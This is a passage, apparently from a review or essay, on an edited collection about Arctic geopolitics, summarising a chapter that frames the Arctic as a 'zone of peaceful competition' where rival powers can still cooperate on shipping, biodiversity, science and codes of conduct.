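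He takes a more cautious view in the collection's opening chapter, which is based on a paper he wrote with the American scholar Oran Young and the Russian scholar Andrei Zagorski. They treat the Arctic as a "zone of peaceful competition". They expect great-power politics to affect Arctic affairs but think rivals can still cooperate on particular tasks, such as agreeing on codes of conduct to prevent armed clashes, managing shipping, protecting biodiversity and linking scientific work. Yang asks less of experts here than in the 2023 note, because they only need to find work that rival governments still have reasons to share. The informal contacts that Xu describes suggest that some such work remains possible, as long as governments let the researchers travel.
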